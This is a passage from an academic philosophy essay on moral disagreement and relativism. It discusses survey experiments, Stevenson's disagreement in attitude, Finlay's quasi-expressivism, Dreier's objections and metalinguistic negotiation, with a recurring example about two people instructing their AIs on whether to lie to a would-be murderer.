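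That 4.7 is surprisingly low for a question about a helicopter in the Napoleonic Wars. Some participants evidently hesitate to say that anyone must be incorrect, even about plain facts, so it is safer to compare the moral answers with the factual ones than with the top of the scale. The basic effect seems robust. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one replication attempt, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, which found the same effect.

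### Disagreeing when both might be right

Sarkissian and colleagues did not ask whether the classmate and the Pentar disagreed. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018), Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe asked about disagreement and error separately. They call two claims exclusionary if at least one of them must be false. When two people disagree about morality, many philosophers infer that their claims are exclusionary. This inference fails for some other kinds of talk. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, but neither has said anything true or false.

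In their first experiment, 248 people recruited online read about Sam, who says that Dylan didn't do anything morally wrong by stabbing the passerby. Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In other versions the speaker Jim interrupts is an Amazonian tribesman or an extraterrestrial. Some participants rated whether at least one of the two judgments must be incorrect, and others whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". For the second experiment, with 521 people, Khoo and Knobe removed the word "No" from Jim's reply and asked directly whether the two speakers disagree. The average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

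| Who sees nothing wrong | One must be incorrect (first experiment) | "No" is appropriate (first experiment) | One must be incorrect (second experiment) | They disagree (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow student | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Tribesman | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

A third experiment, with 299 people, used only extraterrestrials. For the stabbing, participants' average ratings were 5.1 for saying "No" and 3.7 for the claim that someone must be incorrect. When the extraterrestrial said that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter, the averages were 5.6 and 5.2, which was not a statistically significant difference.

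Horgan and Timmons's Martians are much more like us than Pentars are, so a defender of their argument could say that participants doubted whether a Pentar's "wrong" was a moral word. The case would then be like the one in which Outworlders are talking about exercise. But if so, participants should also have doubted that Jim and the extraterrestrial disagreed, and on the whole they did not.

The evidence has limits. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the experiments compare group averages and do not show that any individual thought both that the speakers disagree and that neither need be mistaken. The extraterrestrial ratings of 3.8 and 4.2 are also close to the midpoint, which suggests that people were divided or unsure. The gap between the two questions seems to widen as the speakers become more different, but this pattern was not statistically significant in either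 of the first two experiments (p = 0.12 and p = 0.056). Still, Khoo and Knobe's main claim requires only that in some moral disputes people judge that the speakers disagree without judging that one must be mistaken, and the third experiment gives good evidence of this.

They also suggest how two people could disagree without either being mistaken. On their account, an assertion is a proposal to change what the participants in a conversation take for granted, including which moral norms are in force. Suppose the participants haven't settled whether to use norms that forbid the stabbing or norms that allow it. A speaker who calls the stabbing wrong proposes ruling out the norms that allow it, and a speaker who denies that it is wrong proposes ruling out the norms that forbid it. Accepting both proposals would leave no norms, so the speakers disagree. Until the other participants accept one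 of the proposals, neither claim is true or false.

This explains why people might refuse to call either speaker incorrect, but it explains less well why they would choose the other answer, that both could be correct. Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, adds that the account gets the topic wrong. A conservative and a progressive may well disagree about which moral norm is correct, but they also disagree about a separate question, whether abortion is wrong. Björkholm still takes the surveys to show that a theory of moral disagreement needn't make one side mistaken. On this view, relativists should instead explain what shared topic the two sides disagree about.

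### From survey answers to the meaning of "right"

Khoo and Knobe assume only that their participants understand English, not that they are right about ethics. But suppose someone says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second", and someone elsewhere says "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second". People who know that the speed of light is the same everywhere will presumably say that one of them must be wrong, even though "here" refers to two different places. Similarly, if people say that one of two moral speakers must be wrong, that doesn't show that "right" refers to the same property for both.

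The opposite answer, that neither Jim nor the extraterrestrial has to be mistaken, is more informative. If the meaning of "wrong" guaranteed that one of them was mistaken, people who understood the word should have been able to tell. Many did not, which is some evidence against the view that "wrong", simply by its meaning, expresses the same property whoever uses it. It is not evidence against moral realism. Michael Smith, for example, argues that fully informed and rational people would all converge on the same values, and a survey about the use of "wrong" can't refute that. Khoo and Knobe also concede that participants' opinions about ethics might have overridden their grasp of the word.

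Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, points out that these questions do not measure belief in objective morality either. If two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on, one of them is mistaken, even though the rule is only a convention. Moss (2025) notes a related confusion, that researchers have used the same labels for different positions. Beebe nevertheless concludes that indexical relativism best explains the results, including those of later studies. In one later study, people told to argue to win were more likely than people told to learn from each other to say that one side must be mistaken. Beebe suggests that people who want to learn are more open to changing the norms of the conversation. An opponent could reply that a word's meaning is unlikely to depend on how competitive people feel, so the answers must also be measuring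 something else.

Participants' answers may reflect ordinary reasoning from evidence. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use the amount of agreement about a moral claim to infer whether it is universally true. Someone who hears that a whole tribe sees nothing wrong with the stabbing learns that there is less agreement than they thought. If participants reasoned this way, the meaning of "wrong" leaves open whether both speakers can be right, and people decide that on other grounds. This would support Khoo and Knobe's cautious conclusion better than Beebe's stronger one.

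Even if Beebe is right, the surveys favour relativism about cultures or conversations over the speaker reading. Sam sees nothing wrong with stabbing a stranger, and so appears to have very different standards from the classmate. On the speaker reading, both could easily be right, yet students tended to say that one of them must be wrong. A defender of that reading could reply that the students thought Sam shared the classmate's standards but misapplied them. Unless the students assumed something like this, the same-culture results count against the speaker reading.

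The results support premise 1 of Moore's argument, since people thought that speakers disagreed even when one of them came from another planet. They weaken premise 2, according to which such speakers disagree only if one denies the same property that the other ascribes. Khoo and Knobe studied only disagreement in conversation, so their results don't weaken premise 2 for cases like Finlay's Jeremy and Immanuel, who never speak to each other.

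Ana and Ben belong to the same culture, so participants would probably say that the two disagree and that one of them must be mistaken. The surveys therefore support indexical relativism less strongly for Ana and Ben than for Jim and a Pentar. They also aren't evidence about whether Ana's AI and Ben's AI have the same moral target.

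## Disagreement in attitude and the couple choosing an evening out

Two people are deciding how to spend an evening. One proposes the cinema, and the other doesn't want to go there and proposes the symphony. A proposal isn't true or false, so neither has contradicted the other, but they still disagree. Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), used this example to argue that moral disagreement is of the same kind. If he was right, premise 2 of Moore's argument is false, because Ana and Ben could disagree about whether a lie is right without either denying that it has the property the other ascribes to it.

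Stevenson says that two people disagree in belief when one believes something that the other disbelieves. They disagree in interest when one favours something, the other is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's interest as it is. He later replaced "interest" with "attitude", and philosophers now speak of disagreement in attitude.

The couple can still give each other reasons. One mentions that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the other that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Each hopes that the new fact will change what the other wants, and often it will. But some disagreements in attitude would remain even if both people knew all the facts. Stevenson imagines two people who know everything that would follow from a public dole and still argue about whether it would be good, because one is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold. The sympathetic one may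 still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other's temperament changes. Ana and Ben are in much the same position, since they agree on every fact about the man who wants his former partner's address.

### Stevenson against Moore

Stevenson thought that people use moral words mainly to influence each other. He compared older theories to describing a desert and his own to irrigating it. In his view, "This is good" means something like "I do like this; do so as well", except that a command is too blunt, because people can't start liking something just by trying.

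Stevenson agreed with Moore that people who call something good are not just reporting their own desires. But he thought this showed only that moral words do more than describe.

Stevenson applied the point to Moore in an essay for Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), a collection of critical essays with Moore's replies. He considers a definition on which "X is right" means that the speaker now approves of X. Moore had objected that two people who argue about X would then not differ in opinion. Stevenson replies that this objection works only if "differ in opinion" keeps one meaning. If it means holding beliefs that cannot both be true, the definition does imply that the two people don't differ in opinion, but it is no longer obvious that they do. If it includes disagreement in attitude, they obviously do differ, but the definition doesn't imply otherwise.

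The two people can disagree even when both know that one of them approves and the other doesn't. They are trying to change those attitudes, not "comparing introspective notes", a phrase Stevenson takes from Frank Ramsey. Stevenson concedes that his definition makes it sound as if they were comparing notes. He therefore adds that "right" also has emotive meaning, a lasting tendency to arouse feelings in those who hear it, which makes it suitable for influencing them.

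He extends this to people who change their minds. Someone who calls an act right on Monday and wrong on Friday may have spoken truly both times, according to the definition. The two judgments seem to conflict because the second undoes the influence of the first. This partly answers Brogaard's point that such people say "I was mistaken". It explains why they take back the earlier judgment, but not why they call it an error.

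Moore replied in the same volume, beginning with the question "Is 'right' the name of a characteristic?" In that reply he made a concession to Stevenson's theory, which he later withdrew. While he held to it, he could not treat the difference of opinion between two moral judges as a plain fact that refuted such theories. Withdrawing the concession does not remove the ambiguity that Stevenson had found.

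Stevenson developed the distinction at length in *Ethics and Language* (1944). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he hoped to sharpen the tools of people who deal with moral questions, such as legislators, novelists and clergymen. He also warned against confusing disagreement in attitude with disagreement about what attitudes people have. For example, two pollsters can disagree about how many voters approve of a policy without caring about the policy themselves.

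### From what is said to what is conveyed

Indexical relativists can use Stevenson's account of disagreement without accepting his theory of meaning. They can hold that moral sentences state ordinary facts, which may be compatible, and that the people who utter them also express attitudes, which may clash. Suikkanen lists Harman, David Wong and Dreier among the defenders of this combination. Björnsson and Finlay set it out in detail in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (2010), where they use "contextualism" for a family of theories that includes indexical relativism.

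Their example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Readers think he ought not to. Suppose that Huck has absorbed the moral code of a slave-owning town and that his readers have a different code. Björnsson and Finlay's explanation of the disagreement then goes as follows:

1. Huck believes that he ought, relative to the town's code, to turn Jim in. This is true.
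2. His readers believe that it is not the case that he ought, relative to their code, to turn Jim in. This is also true, and compatible with what Huck believes.
3. Huck subscribes to the town's code and his readers subscribe to theirs. To subscribe to a moral code is, among other things, generally to prefer that people follow it.
4. Huck's belief and his preference together commit him to favouring turning Jim in. His readers' belief and preference commit them to opposing it.
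5. So Huck and his readers disagree about what to do in his situation, although none of their beliefs contradict each other.

If Huck says that he ought to turn Jim in, his listeners can also work out what he favours, because they know that people generally want others to follow the codes they subscribe to. Someone who says "it's cold in here" can similarly convey a wish to have the window shut, though the sentence is only about the temperature. Finlay calls this the quasi-expressivist account. Like an expressivist, he explains moral disagreement by the attitudes speakers express, but he thinks they express these attitudes by what they do in speaking, not by what their sentences mean.

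On Finlay's version, the clashing attitudes are towards an action, such as Huck's turning Jim in, rather than towards a moral code or the use of a word. One of his reasons is that relativists also need to explain agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben both say that an AI ought to refuse to help a poisoner. They seem to agree, but on the relativist's account they have ascribed different properties to the refusal, so they have not asserted the same thing. They don't agree about which moral code to accept either. Their agreement consists in both being in favour of the refusal.

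Step 3 is the weakest. Björnsson and Finlay say only that subscribers "generally" have the preference, and they mention a counterexample from Michael Ridge. People sometimes hope that a political opponent will do something immoral, such as taking a bribe, and so turn out to be unfit for office, even though they judge that the opponent ought not to do it. The attitude that matters must therefore be more specific than wanting people to behave well, and Björnsson and Finlay do not say in this paper what it is.

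### Why people call the other claim false

Huck's readers oppose what he favours, but they also say that his belief is false, although by step 1 it is true. Björnsson and Finlay answer that people often respond to something other than what a speaker has asserted. For example, if someone says "I can't believe how healthy John looks", a friend may reply "No, neither can I", where the "no" doesn't deny anything the first speaker said.

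Björnsson and Finlay argue that the same thing happens when people give advice. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as water rises, and a rescuer who doesn't know which shaft they are in has enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would drown them all, and blocking neither would save nine. The rescuer concludes that he ought to block neither. Then a physicist who knows that the miners are in shaft A arrives and says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The rescuer was right about what he ought to do given his own information, and the physicist has no reason to deny it, but it would be perverse to stop and say so while lives are at stake. The physicist instead assesses the rescuer's claim as if he had made it with the better information. Björnsson and Finlay think we similarly assess Huck's claim as if he had made it relative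 to our code, because that is the code we want people to act on.

The comparison gives them only limited support, as they partly acknowledge. The rescuer has good reason to adopt the physicist's information because both want to save the miners, but Huck has no such reason to adopt his readers' code.

Suikkanen objects that "what she just said is false" normally denies exactly what the speaker asserted. If Ann says that someone told her about a theft, this reply can only mean that nobody told her about it. It looks ad hoc to suppose that the phrase works differently when the topic is moral.

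Finlay no longer relies on the 2010 answer alone, partly because of a similar example. Suppose one person says "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner" and another would rather have Thai. The second person cannot express that preference by saying "That's false". The 2010 answer seems to allow this reply, because the first person's sentence would be false if the second person said it, and the second person's own preference is what matters to them.

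Finlay now relies more on the idea that people don't realise their moral words are relative. Everyone knows that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but even specialists argue about whether "ought" is relative to standards. People also can't easily tell whether a moral dispute comes from different standards or from different beliefs about what shared standards require. Many disputes are of the second kind, and people with different standards do disagree in attitude, so they would naturally assume that they are contradicting each other.

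This makes ordinary speakers wrong about their own words, which Moore found hardly possible. But their mistake is smaller than the one he had in mind, because they are right that they disagree and wrong only about the kind of disagreement. Finlay also cites the surveys in which many participants hesitated to call either side incorrect, and admits that this fits poorly with the claim that people don't notice the relativity. He suggests that some people are more aware of it than others and will be more reluctant to say "false", which researchers could test.

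Suikkanen would prefer to find a claim that one speaker makes and the other rejects. The proposal is that someone who says "eating meat is wrong" makes several claims at once, each relative to the code of a different community the speaker belongs to, and that the listener should respond to the claims that would most help the two of them coordinate their actions. This is difficult to apply to a vegan and a meat-eater who share no community smaller than humanity. In that case Suikkanen falls back on the code that most people accept, but the vegan presumably knows that this code allows eating meat. The meat-eater would then be rejecting a claim that the vegan doesn't believe either.

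### Headaches and the last painkiller

Dreier asks why a clash of attitudes should count as a disagreement when many other differences between people do not. Suppose we introduce the sentence "It is throbby in here", which people may assert only when they have a headache. One person has a headache and says it, so the assertion is in order. Another, who feels fine, objects that it isn't throbby. People could talk this way, but these two would not disagree about anything, because both know that one has a headache and the other doesn't.

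Dreier first uses the game against truth relativists who explain disagreement by the rules for challenging and defending assertions. But anyone who explains disagreement by attitudes must also say how one person approving of a lie while another disapproves differs from one person having a headache while another doesn't. Dreier points out that I feel challenged by your state of mind only if I already think of it as disagreeing with mine. So the difference can't be explained by saying that a clash of attitudes feels uncomfortable and gives people a reason to settle it.

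A more promising answer, which Dreier develops from a suggestion by Paul Horwich, is that attitudes disagree when they lead people to work against each other. If you think we ought to save the whales and I think we ought to spend the money on something else, I fail to the extent that you succeed. Now suppose we both have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller left. You think people ought to put up with pain, and I think they ought to treat it. We disagree, yet you would let me take the pill. If you came round to my view, we would agree and then fight over it. So people can disagree without working against each other, and agreeing can sometimes make them do so. This is also a problem for the simpler proposal, which Björkholm discusses, that two attitudes conflict when they cannot both be satisfied.

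Dreier tentatively suggests starting with preferences instead. You can't coherently prefer taking the last dumpling to leaving it, prefer being polite to being rude, and know that taking it would be rude. Once you notice the problem, you have to change your mind about something. Perhaps, then, your attitude disagrees with mine if I could not add it to my own without changing my mind. This gives the right result about the painkiller, because nobody can coherently prefer both that people take medicine for pain and that they put up with it. It also rules out the headache game, because headaches can't be coherent or incoherent.

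Björkholm reports Teresa Marques's objection that attitudes which conflict within one person may not conflict between two people. If I intend both to stop smoking and to have a cigarette, my intentions conflict. But if I intend to stop and you intend to have a cigarette, we needn't disagree.

Allan Gibbard's version of expressivism suggests a way round this. As Dreier explains it, when Cleo says "Anthony ought to give battle", she expresses a plan to give battle if she is ever in Anthony's circumstances, including everything about Anthony that matters to the choice, even an angry mood. If Brutus says that Anthony ought not to give battle, he expresses the opposite plan for the same circumstances. My intention to stop smoking doesn't clash with your intention to have a cigarette, because each concerns only our own circumstances. But if I also planned not to smoke in your circumstances, that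 plan would clash with your intention, and it is roughly what I would express by saying that you ought not to smoke.

This deals with Marques's example, but it doesn't explain why opposite plans for the same circumstances are a disagreement and not just a difference. Dreier admits he has no satisfying account of why preferences have to be coherent, beyond their close relation to choices. He also recognizes that if nobody can provide one, it might turn out that people really disagree only when one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. In that case, neither relativists nor expressivists could rely on attitudes.

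### "Not required" and "forbidden"

Dreier's other objection concerns the word "not". Judith thinks you ought to write an invitation by hand, and Gibbard would say that she plans to write it by hand if she is in your circumstances. There are three places to add a negation to the report of what she thinks:

| Report | Judith's view of writing by hand | Her plan for your circumstances |
|---|---|---|
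| Judith does not think that you ought to write it by hand | She may have no view | She may have no plan |
| Judith thinks it is not the case that you ought to write it by hand | Not required | ? |
| Judith thinks that you ought not to write it by hand | Forbidden | Not to write it by hand |

If Judith thinks handwriting is optional, it is unclear what should replace the question mark. It can't be a plan not to write by hand, because that is the plan of someone who thinks handwriting is forbidden. It can't be indecision either, because Judith changes her mind if she goes from thinking handwriting is optional to thinking it is required. An undecided planner who settles on writing by hand makes a decision without changing her mind, just as someone who has no idea whether our galaxy has an odd number of stars doesn't change her mind when she learns that it does.

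An expressivist might say that when Judith thinks handwriting is optional, she is simply disagreeing with everyone who thinks it is required. But then the expressivist needs to explain what disagreeing with a plan is, if it isn't having an incompatible plan.

Indexical relativists give moral sentences ordinary truth conditions, so "not required" and "forbidden" ascribe different properties, whatever anyone plans. But they face the same problem when they use attitudes to explain disagreement. Suppose Ben had held the milder view that an AI may give the violent man a false address but doesn't have to, while Ana says it has to. Both may be speaking truly by their own standards, so the relativist has to find a clash in their attitudes. But although Ana favours the lie, Ben would not be against it.

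Dreier proposes that Judith is indifferent between writing by hand and printing, which is not the same as being undecided. Someone who doesn't mind which of two colas they get is indifferent, while someone who can't decide between a soft drink and water is undecided. Nobody can coherently prefer one option and be indifferent between the two, so Judith's indifference would clash with the preference of someone who thinks handwriting is required.

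This works well for invitations, but less well for morality. Many people think that nobody is required to give a kidney to a stranger, yet they would prefer more people to do it. They still disagree with someone who thinks donating is a duty. The attitude involved may have more to do with blame than with preference. Dreier leaves room for this by allowing that moral statements may express some other attitude with a similar connection to choice.

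### Judgments that nobody hears

People also make moral judgments without telling anyone. If Ana and Ben silently reach opposite conclusions about whether the lie is right, they don't disagree by Stevenson's definition, which requires at least one of them to be trying to change the other's attitude. The definition also rules out a disagreement between Finlay's Jeremy and Immanuel, who never speak to each other.

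Finlay drops that requirement. For him, it is enough that the two people have conflicting attitudes towards the same act, whether or not they express them. None of the five steps about Huck depended on anyone speaking. Björnsson and Finlay add that when readers reject a fictional boy's belief, they are deciding what to do in situations like his, and that their criticism is a kind of simulated demand.

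Björkholm mentions two other replies. The first is that the theory covers only disagreement in conversation, but then it doesn't answer Moore, whose argument applies equally to people who never meet. The second is that two people disagree if they would disagree in a conversation. But what would happen there depends on more than what they think now. Immanuel might give way out of politeness, or Jeremy might persuade him in the first minute, and they would still have disagreed beforehand.

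A person thinking alone can also be torn over a moral question. In the 1942 essay, Stevenson says that someone trying to decide whether an act is right usually has conflicting attitudes towards it and is trying to resolve the conflict. On this view, private deliberation is more like an argument between two people than like introspection.

The attitude account is harder to apply when someone makes a moral judgment without a matching attitude. Björnsson and Finlay hold that an ordinary moral belief has two parts, a belief about what some standard requires and a subscription to that standard. An anthropologist who knows what a tribe's code requires has only the first part, and so has not made a moral judgment of the relevant kind. If they are right, every such judgment includes an attitude that can clash with another person's. But this reply relies on the internalism that motivated indexical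 relativism. Anyone who thinks a person can sincerely judge a lie to be wrong and not care will think that person still disagrees with Ana, and the attitude account can't explain how.

### What Ana and Ben clash over

On this account, Ana and Ben can each accept that what the other says about the false address is true and still disagree, because Ana wants AIs to deceive the man and Ben wants them not to. If each cared only about their own AI, both could have what they wanted, and they would differ only as two people who order different meals do. But their standards apply to any AI in that situation, so Ana also wants Ben's AI to lie and Ben also wants Ana's to refuse. If they had to agree on one rule for both AIs, at least one of them wouldn't get what they wanted. Their disagreement doesn't change the content of either instruction, however, and whether the two AIs would come into conflict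 is a separate question.

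## Metalinguistic negotiation and the missionary among cannibals

The couple choosing between the cinema and the symphony want different things but aren't at odds over a word, unlike the missionary and the cannibals in R. M. Hare's most famous example, from *The Language of Morals* (1952). The missionary arrives on an island where the cannibals use "good" as he does, to praise people and their actions. He praises the meek and gentle, while they praise bold and burly people who collect more scalps than average. The cannibals understand that he is commending the people he calls good, and they are surprised only by whom he chooses.

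Hare thought that the missionary and the cannibals must mean the same thing by "good". If the word meant, among other things, "doing no murder" to him and "productive of maximum scalps" to them, he could call a scalp collector "not good" and they could call the same man "good" without contradicting each other. But they plainly disagree. Hare concluded that "good" gets its meaning from the attitude people use it to express, which is the same on both sides, and not from a description of the people they praise.

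Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, agree that the missionary and the cannibals disagree but reject Hare's inference. They disown the story's stereotypes but use it because it has been influential. In their view, people often disagree while meaning different things by the same word, because they are also arguing, usually without realising it, about how to use that word, which Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation. Like the appeal to attitudes, this gives relativists a way to reject premise 2 of Moore's argument.

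### Disagreeing while both speak truly

Plunkett and Sundell use a deliberately broad idea of disagreement, on which two people disagree only if one accepts something, such as a belief or a plan, whose demands are rationally incompatible with those of something the other accepts. Disagreement in this sense depends on what people accept, however they put it into words. Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute canonical if the speakers' sentences literally express the conflicting contents, and they grant that speakers in a canonical dispute very probably mean the same thing by their words. They object that philosophers assume, without argument, that moral disputes are canonical.

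People can disagree even when both have said something literally true. Suppose one person says "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom", and another replies "No, there are two." On a common but contested analysis, "one" literally means at least one, and listeners infer that the speaker means exactly one. Helium has two protons, so on this analysis both statements are literally true. The two people still disagree, because they have conveyed different exact numbers.

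These two people mean the same thing by "one". For a disagreement between people who don't share a meaning, Plunkett and Sundell use an example from the linguist Chris Barker. A newcomer at a party asks what counts as tall in this country. The physicist Richard Feynman is standing in plain view, and the host answers, "Around here, Feynman is tall." The newcomer can already see how tall Feynman is, so the answer gives information only about the local use of "tall". Another guest might object, "No, Feynman is not tall." The host and the guest would then be disagreeing about where people in that country draw the line, which is a matter of fact.

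Sometimes there is no such fact to report. Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are making. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and no rule fixes how hot chili must be to count as spicy, so each speaks truly by their own threshold. But Oscar also conveys that they should use "spicy" in a way that applies to this chili, and Callie conveys that they should not. Those views conflict, even though neither cook states them openly. The choice of word matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice, although the definition of "spicy" doesn't require them to.

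The same thing can happen with words that have no adjustable threshold. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. The speakers knew which races the horse had won, but one applied "athlete" to animals and the other never did. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell (2023) distinguish such cases from the chili case. Oscar and Callie agree on the standing rule for "spicy" and disagree about where to set the threshold on this occasion, whereas the radio speakers disagree about the rule itself, which Kaplan would call the word's character.

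The choice of definition matters more for the word "torture". The United Nations has defined it as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. If one person uses the first definition to say that waterboarding is torture and another uses the second to deny it, both may be speaking truly. But they still have to decide which definition to use when they debate the treatment of prisoners.

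The false address fits the same pattern:

| Disputed sentence | Standard that makes it true | Standard that makes it false | What depends on the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chili is spicy" | Oscar's threshold | Callie's threshold | Whether the cooks add more spice |
| "Secretariat is an athlete" | One that includes animals | One that excludes animals | Who receives a kind of esteem |
| "Waterboarding is torture" | The United Nations definition | The former Justice Department definition | How officials may treat prisoners |
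| "Giving the false address is right" | Ana's | Ben's | What AIs tell the violent man |

Plunkett and Sundell suggest that speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth might be negotiating in this way over "morally right". Whatever people call morally right tends to guide how they treat others and what they hold each other responsible for, so each side has good reason to want the phrase to express its own concept. They add that their account is most useful to theories accused of losing disagreement, and cite the theory in Dreier's 1990 paper as an example.

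However, indexical relativists can't adopt the account quite as it stands. Oscar and Callie can settle on a threshold for "spicy" because a conversation can set it, but on the speaker reading, Ana can't change what Ben's "right" refers to by getting him to agree to a way of talking. For that to change, either Ben must change his standards or the two of them must give the word a new character, so that it refers to standards they choose together. If Ana is proposing the new character, she is asking Ben to stop using "right" in the way indexical relativists say everyone uses it.

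### "We are not arguing about a word"

Ana would probably be annoyed to hear that she and Ben are arguing about the word "right", because she thinks they are arguing about whether an AI should lie to a would-be murderer.

Plunkett and Sundell answer that a dispute's immediate topic can differ from the reason people care about it. Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car to buy. Similarly, the radio speakers may argue about what "athlete" should mean because they differ over whether horses deserve a certain kind of praise. We also shouldn't expect ordinary speakers to know whether they have expressed a disagreement literally or only conveyed it, since specialists often can't agree about that. Speakers do know that they disagree and that the outcome matters, and the account is consistent with both.

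A common test for a merely verbal dispute is to restate it without the troublesome word and see whether anything is left to argue about. If a British diner says that burgers come with chips and an American denies it, the argument ends once they learn that one means French fries and the other means crisps. But if the two were writing a menu for the same catering company, they would still have to decide which word to print, even though they understood each other. People may also have tactical reasons to reject a paraphrase. An official who agreed to call waterboarding "torture as the United Nations defines it" and then dropped the matter would have given up much of what made the word worth arguing over.

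These answers show that people can care a great deal about words, but they don't explain why people treat their own use of a moral word as something that could be mistaken. If a speaker's own usage settled what a word meant, an official who defined "torture" as giving sweets to prisoners could truthfully report torture whenever a guard handed over some chocolate. Or suppose a more ordinary official denies that waterboarding is torture, then learns what it does to people and changes position. That official will say "I was wrong about torture", not "I have adopted a better meaning for the word". People who correct themselves like this seem to think that they and those who argued with them were talking about the same thing all along.

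The account can allow for some error of this kind, because one use of a word can be better than another. For a biology lesson, a definition of "fruit" that includes tomatoes is better than a chef's, because it groups things that belong together in nature. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, add that people may be able to replace a concept without changing the subject, as physicists arguably did when relativity gave them a new concept of mass. The official could then have chosen a poor concept and still have been wrong about torture. But if Ana and Ben can share a topic in this sense, it is harder to explain why they don't also share a meaning.

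### Learning from people with other standards

Some relativists think that moral claims are relative to a community's norms. They usually add that different communities' norms conflict and that no set is uniquely correct. This makes disputes between communities hard for them to explain. If the two sides really disagree, it seems that one must be mistaken, but if they don't, it is unclear how their norms conflict. Relativists can reply that the two sides have clashing attitudes and neither is at fault. But if such disagreements are always faultless, it is hard to see why either side should reconsider its view when it discovers one.

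People often think they should reconsider their view when someone disagrees with them. In David Christensen's example, friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each and another gets $45. Both have good reason to check their sums. If they disagree about whether liquorice is tasty, neither has much reason to reconsider. When someone from another culture thinks it wrong to eat animals and you don't, the disagreement seems to fall between these cases.

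Metalinguistic negotiation gives relativists a way to explain this. If the word "wrong" serves a purpose in people's lives, one community's norms may suit that purpose better than another's. People who speak truly by their own norms can then still be at fault for using norms that serve the purpose badly. Sundell makes a similar point about someone baking cupcakes who speaks truly in calling things "tasty" but makes a mistake by using a standard badly suited to cupcakes. If both communities' norms serve the purpose equally well, nobody is at fault. Since the two sides can't tell in advance which situation they are in, each has some reason to reconsider its norms. They don't have to end up with a common rule, since the meat-eater may simply learn something from the exchange and go home.

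The survey averages for judges from another culture or another planet were near the middle of the scale. That fits this mixed picture, but it would also fit if participants were just unsure. Relativists who use this defence also have to give up the idea that all moral systems are equally valid. Velleman and David Wong can accept this more easily than most, since they already think that moral systems share a function.

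But this defence works only if the two sides agree about what the job is, and they may not. Ana might say that "right" is for picking out what makes people's lives go best, and Ben might say that it is for telling people what they can count on from each other. If so, they aren't disagreeing about which concept does a given job better, because each has a different job in mind. They could both accept a vaguer description, such as "guiding conduct", but either concept could guide conduct well. So the disagreement could disappear over the purpose of the word, just as it did over acts under relativism.

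### The seduced art critic

An imaginary critic has never given a certain painter a good review. Her paintings are exceptional, but the critic is ignorant, sexist and interested only in fame and money. Then the painter seduces him. He becomes infatuated, thinks well of everything she does, and writes that her painting is beautiful.

In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques (2017) uses this story to argue that negotiating how to use an evaluative word is not enough for an evaluative dispute. The critic's reasons for using "beautiful" as he does fit the interests and goals of the people in the conversation, but they have nothing to do with what the painting is like. Marques thinks a dispute about beauty has to depend on aesthetic considerations, and that a real disagreement must be more than an attempt to manipulate people into sharing one's view. People can negotiate the use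 of a word without meeting either condition.

Her main target is Sundell's later proposal that "beautiful" and "tasty" are no more evaluative in meaning than "tall" is. She conjectures that her conclusion extends to other evaluative words. For a moral example, if a lab's lawyers argued for a narrow definition of "right" because it would be cheaper to comply with, they would be negotiating over a moral word without having a moral dispute with anyone.

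A defender can reply that not every such negotiation has to count as a moral dispute. Plunkett and Sundell stress that speakers negotiate over words for different reasons and appeal to different kinds of norms, so a relativist could count only the negotiations in which people appeal to moral considerations. That seems fair, but the relativist then needs something other than the negotiation to explain what makes a consideration moral.

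Marques also argues that disagreement doesn't require negotiation. Two people who have never met can agree about every formal feature of a painting and still disagree about whether it is beautiful. They have had no conversation in which to set a standard, and they share no goal that would give them a reason to use the word in the same way. She cites experiments suggesting that the standard for "beautiful" doesn't depend on the immediate situation the way the standard for "tall" does.

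Plunkett and Sundell had already considered the moral version of this worry. They reply that people can hold opposite views about which concept should guide their lives before they meet or even share a language. When they meet, they express those views by negotiating over a word. Finlay's Jeremy and Immanuel, who never speak to each other, could therefore still disagree about which concept should guide their lives.

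This reply works only if Immanuel has an opinion about which concept should guide action. Perhaps his opinion about whether to tell the truth to the axe-wielding maniac commits him to one. But he and Jeremy already disagree about whether to tell the maniac the truth. Finlay's explanation, on which they have conflicting attitudes towards the act itself, needs fewer assumptions.

### The word "should"

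Oscar and Callie convey views about how they *should* use "spicy". Nobody needs to worry about "should" in a kitchen, but an indexical relativist does, because the reasons for thinking that "right" depends on the speaker seem to apply to "should" as well. If it does, the account runs into trouble with Ana and Ben as follows:

1. Ana says that giving the false address is right, and Ben says that it isn't. Both speak truly by their own standards.
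2. The account therefore looks for the disagreement in what they convey. Ana conveys that they should use "right" so that it applies to the lie, and Ben conveys that they should not.
3. But if "should" depends on the speaker's standards, Ana has conveyed only that her standards favour using the word in her way, and Ben has conveyed only that his don't. Both may be correct, so these views don't conflict either.
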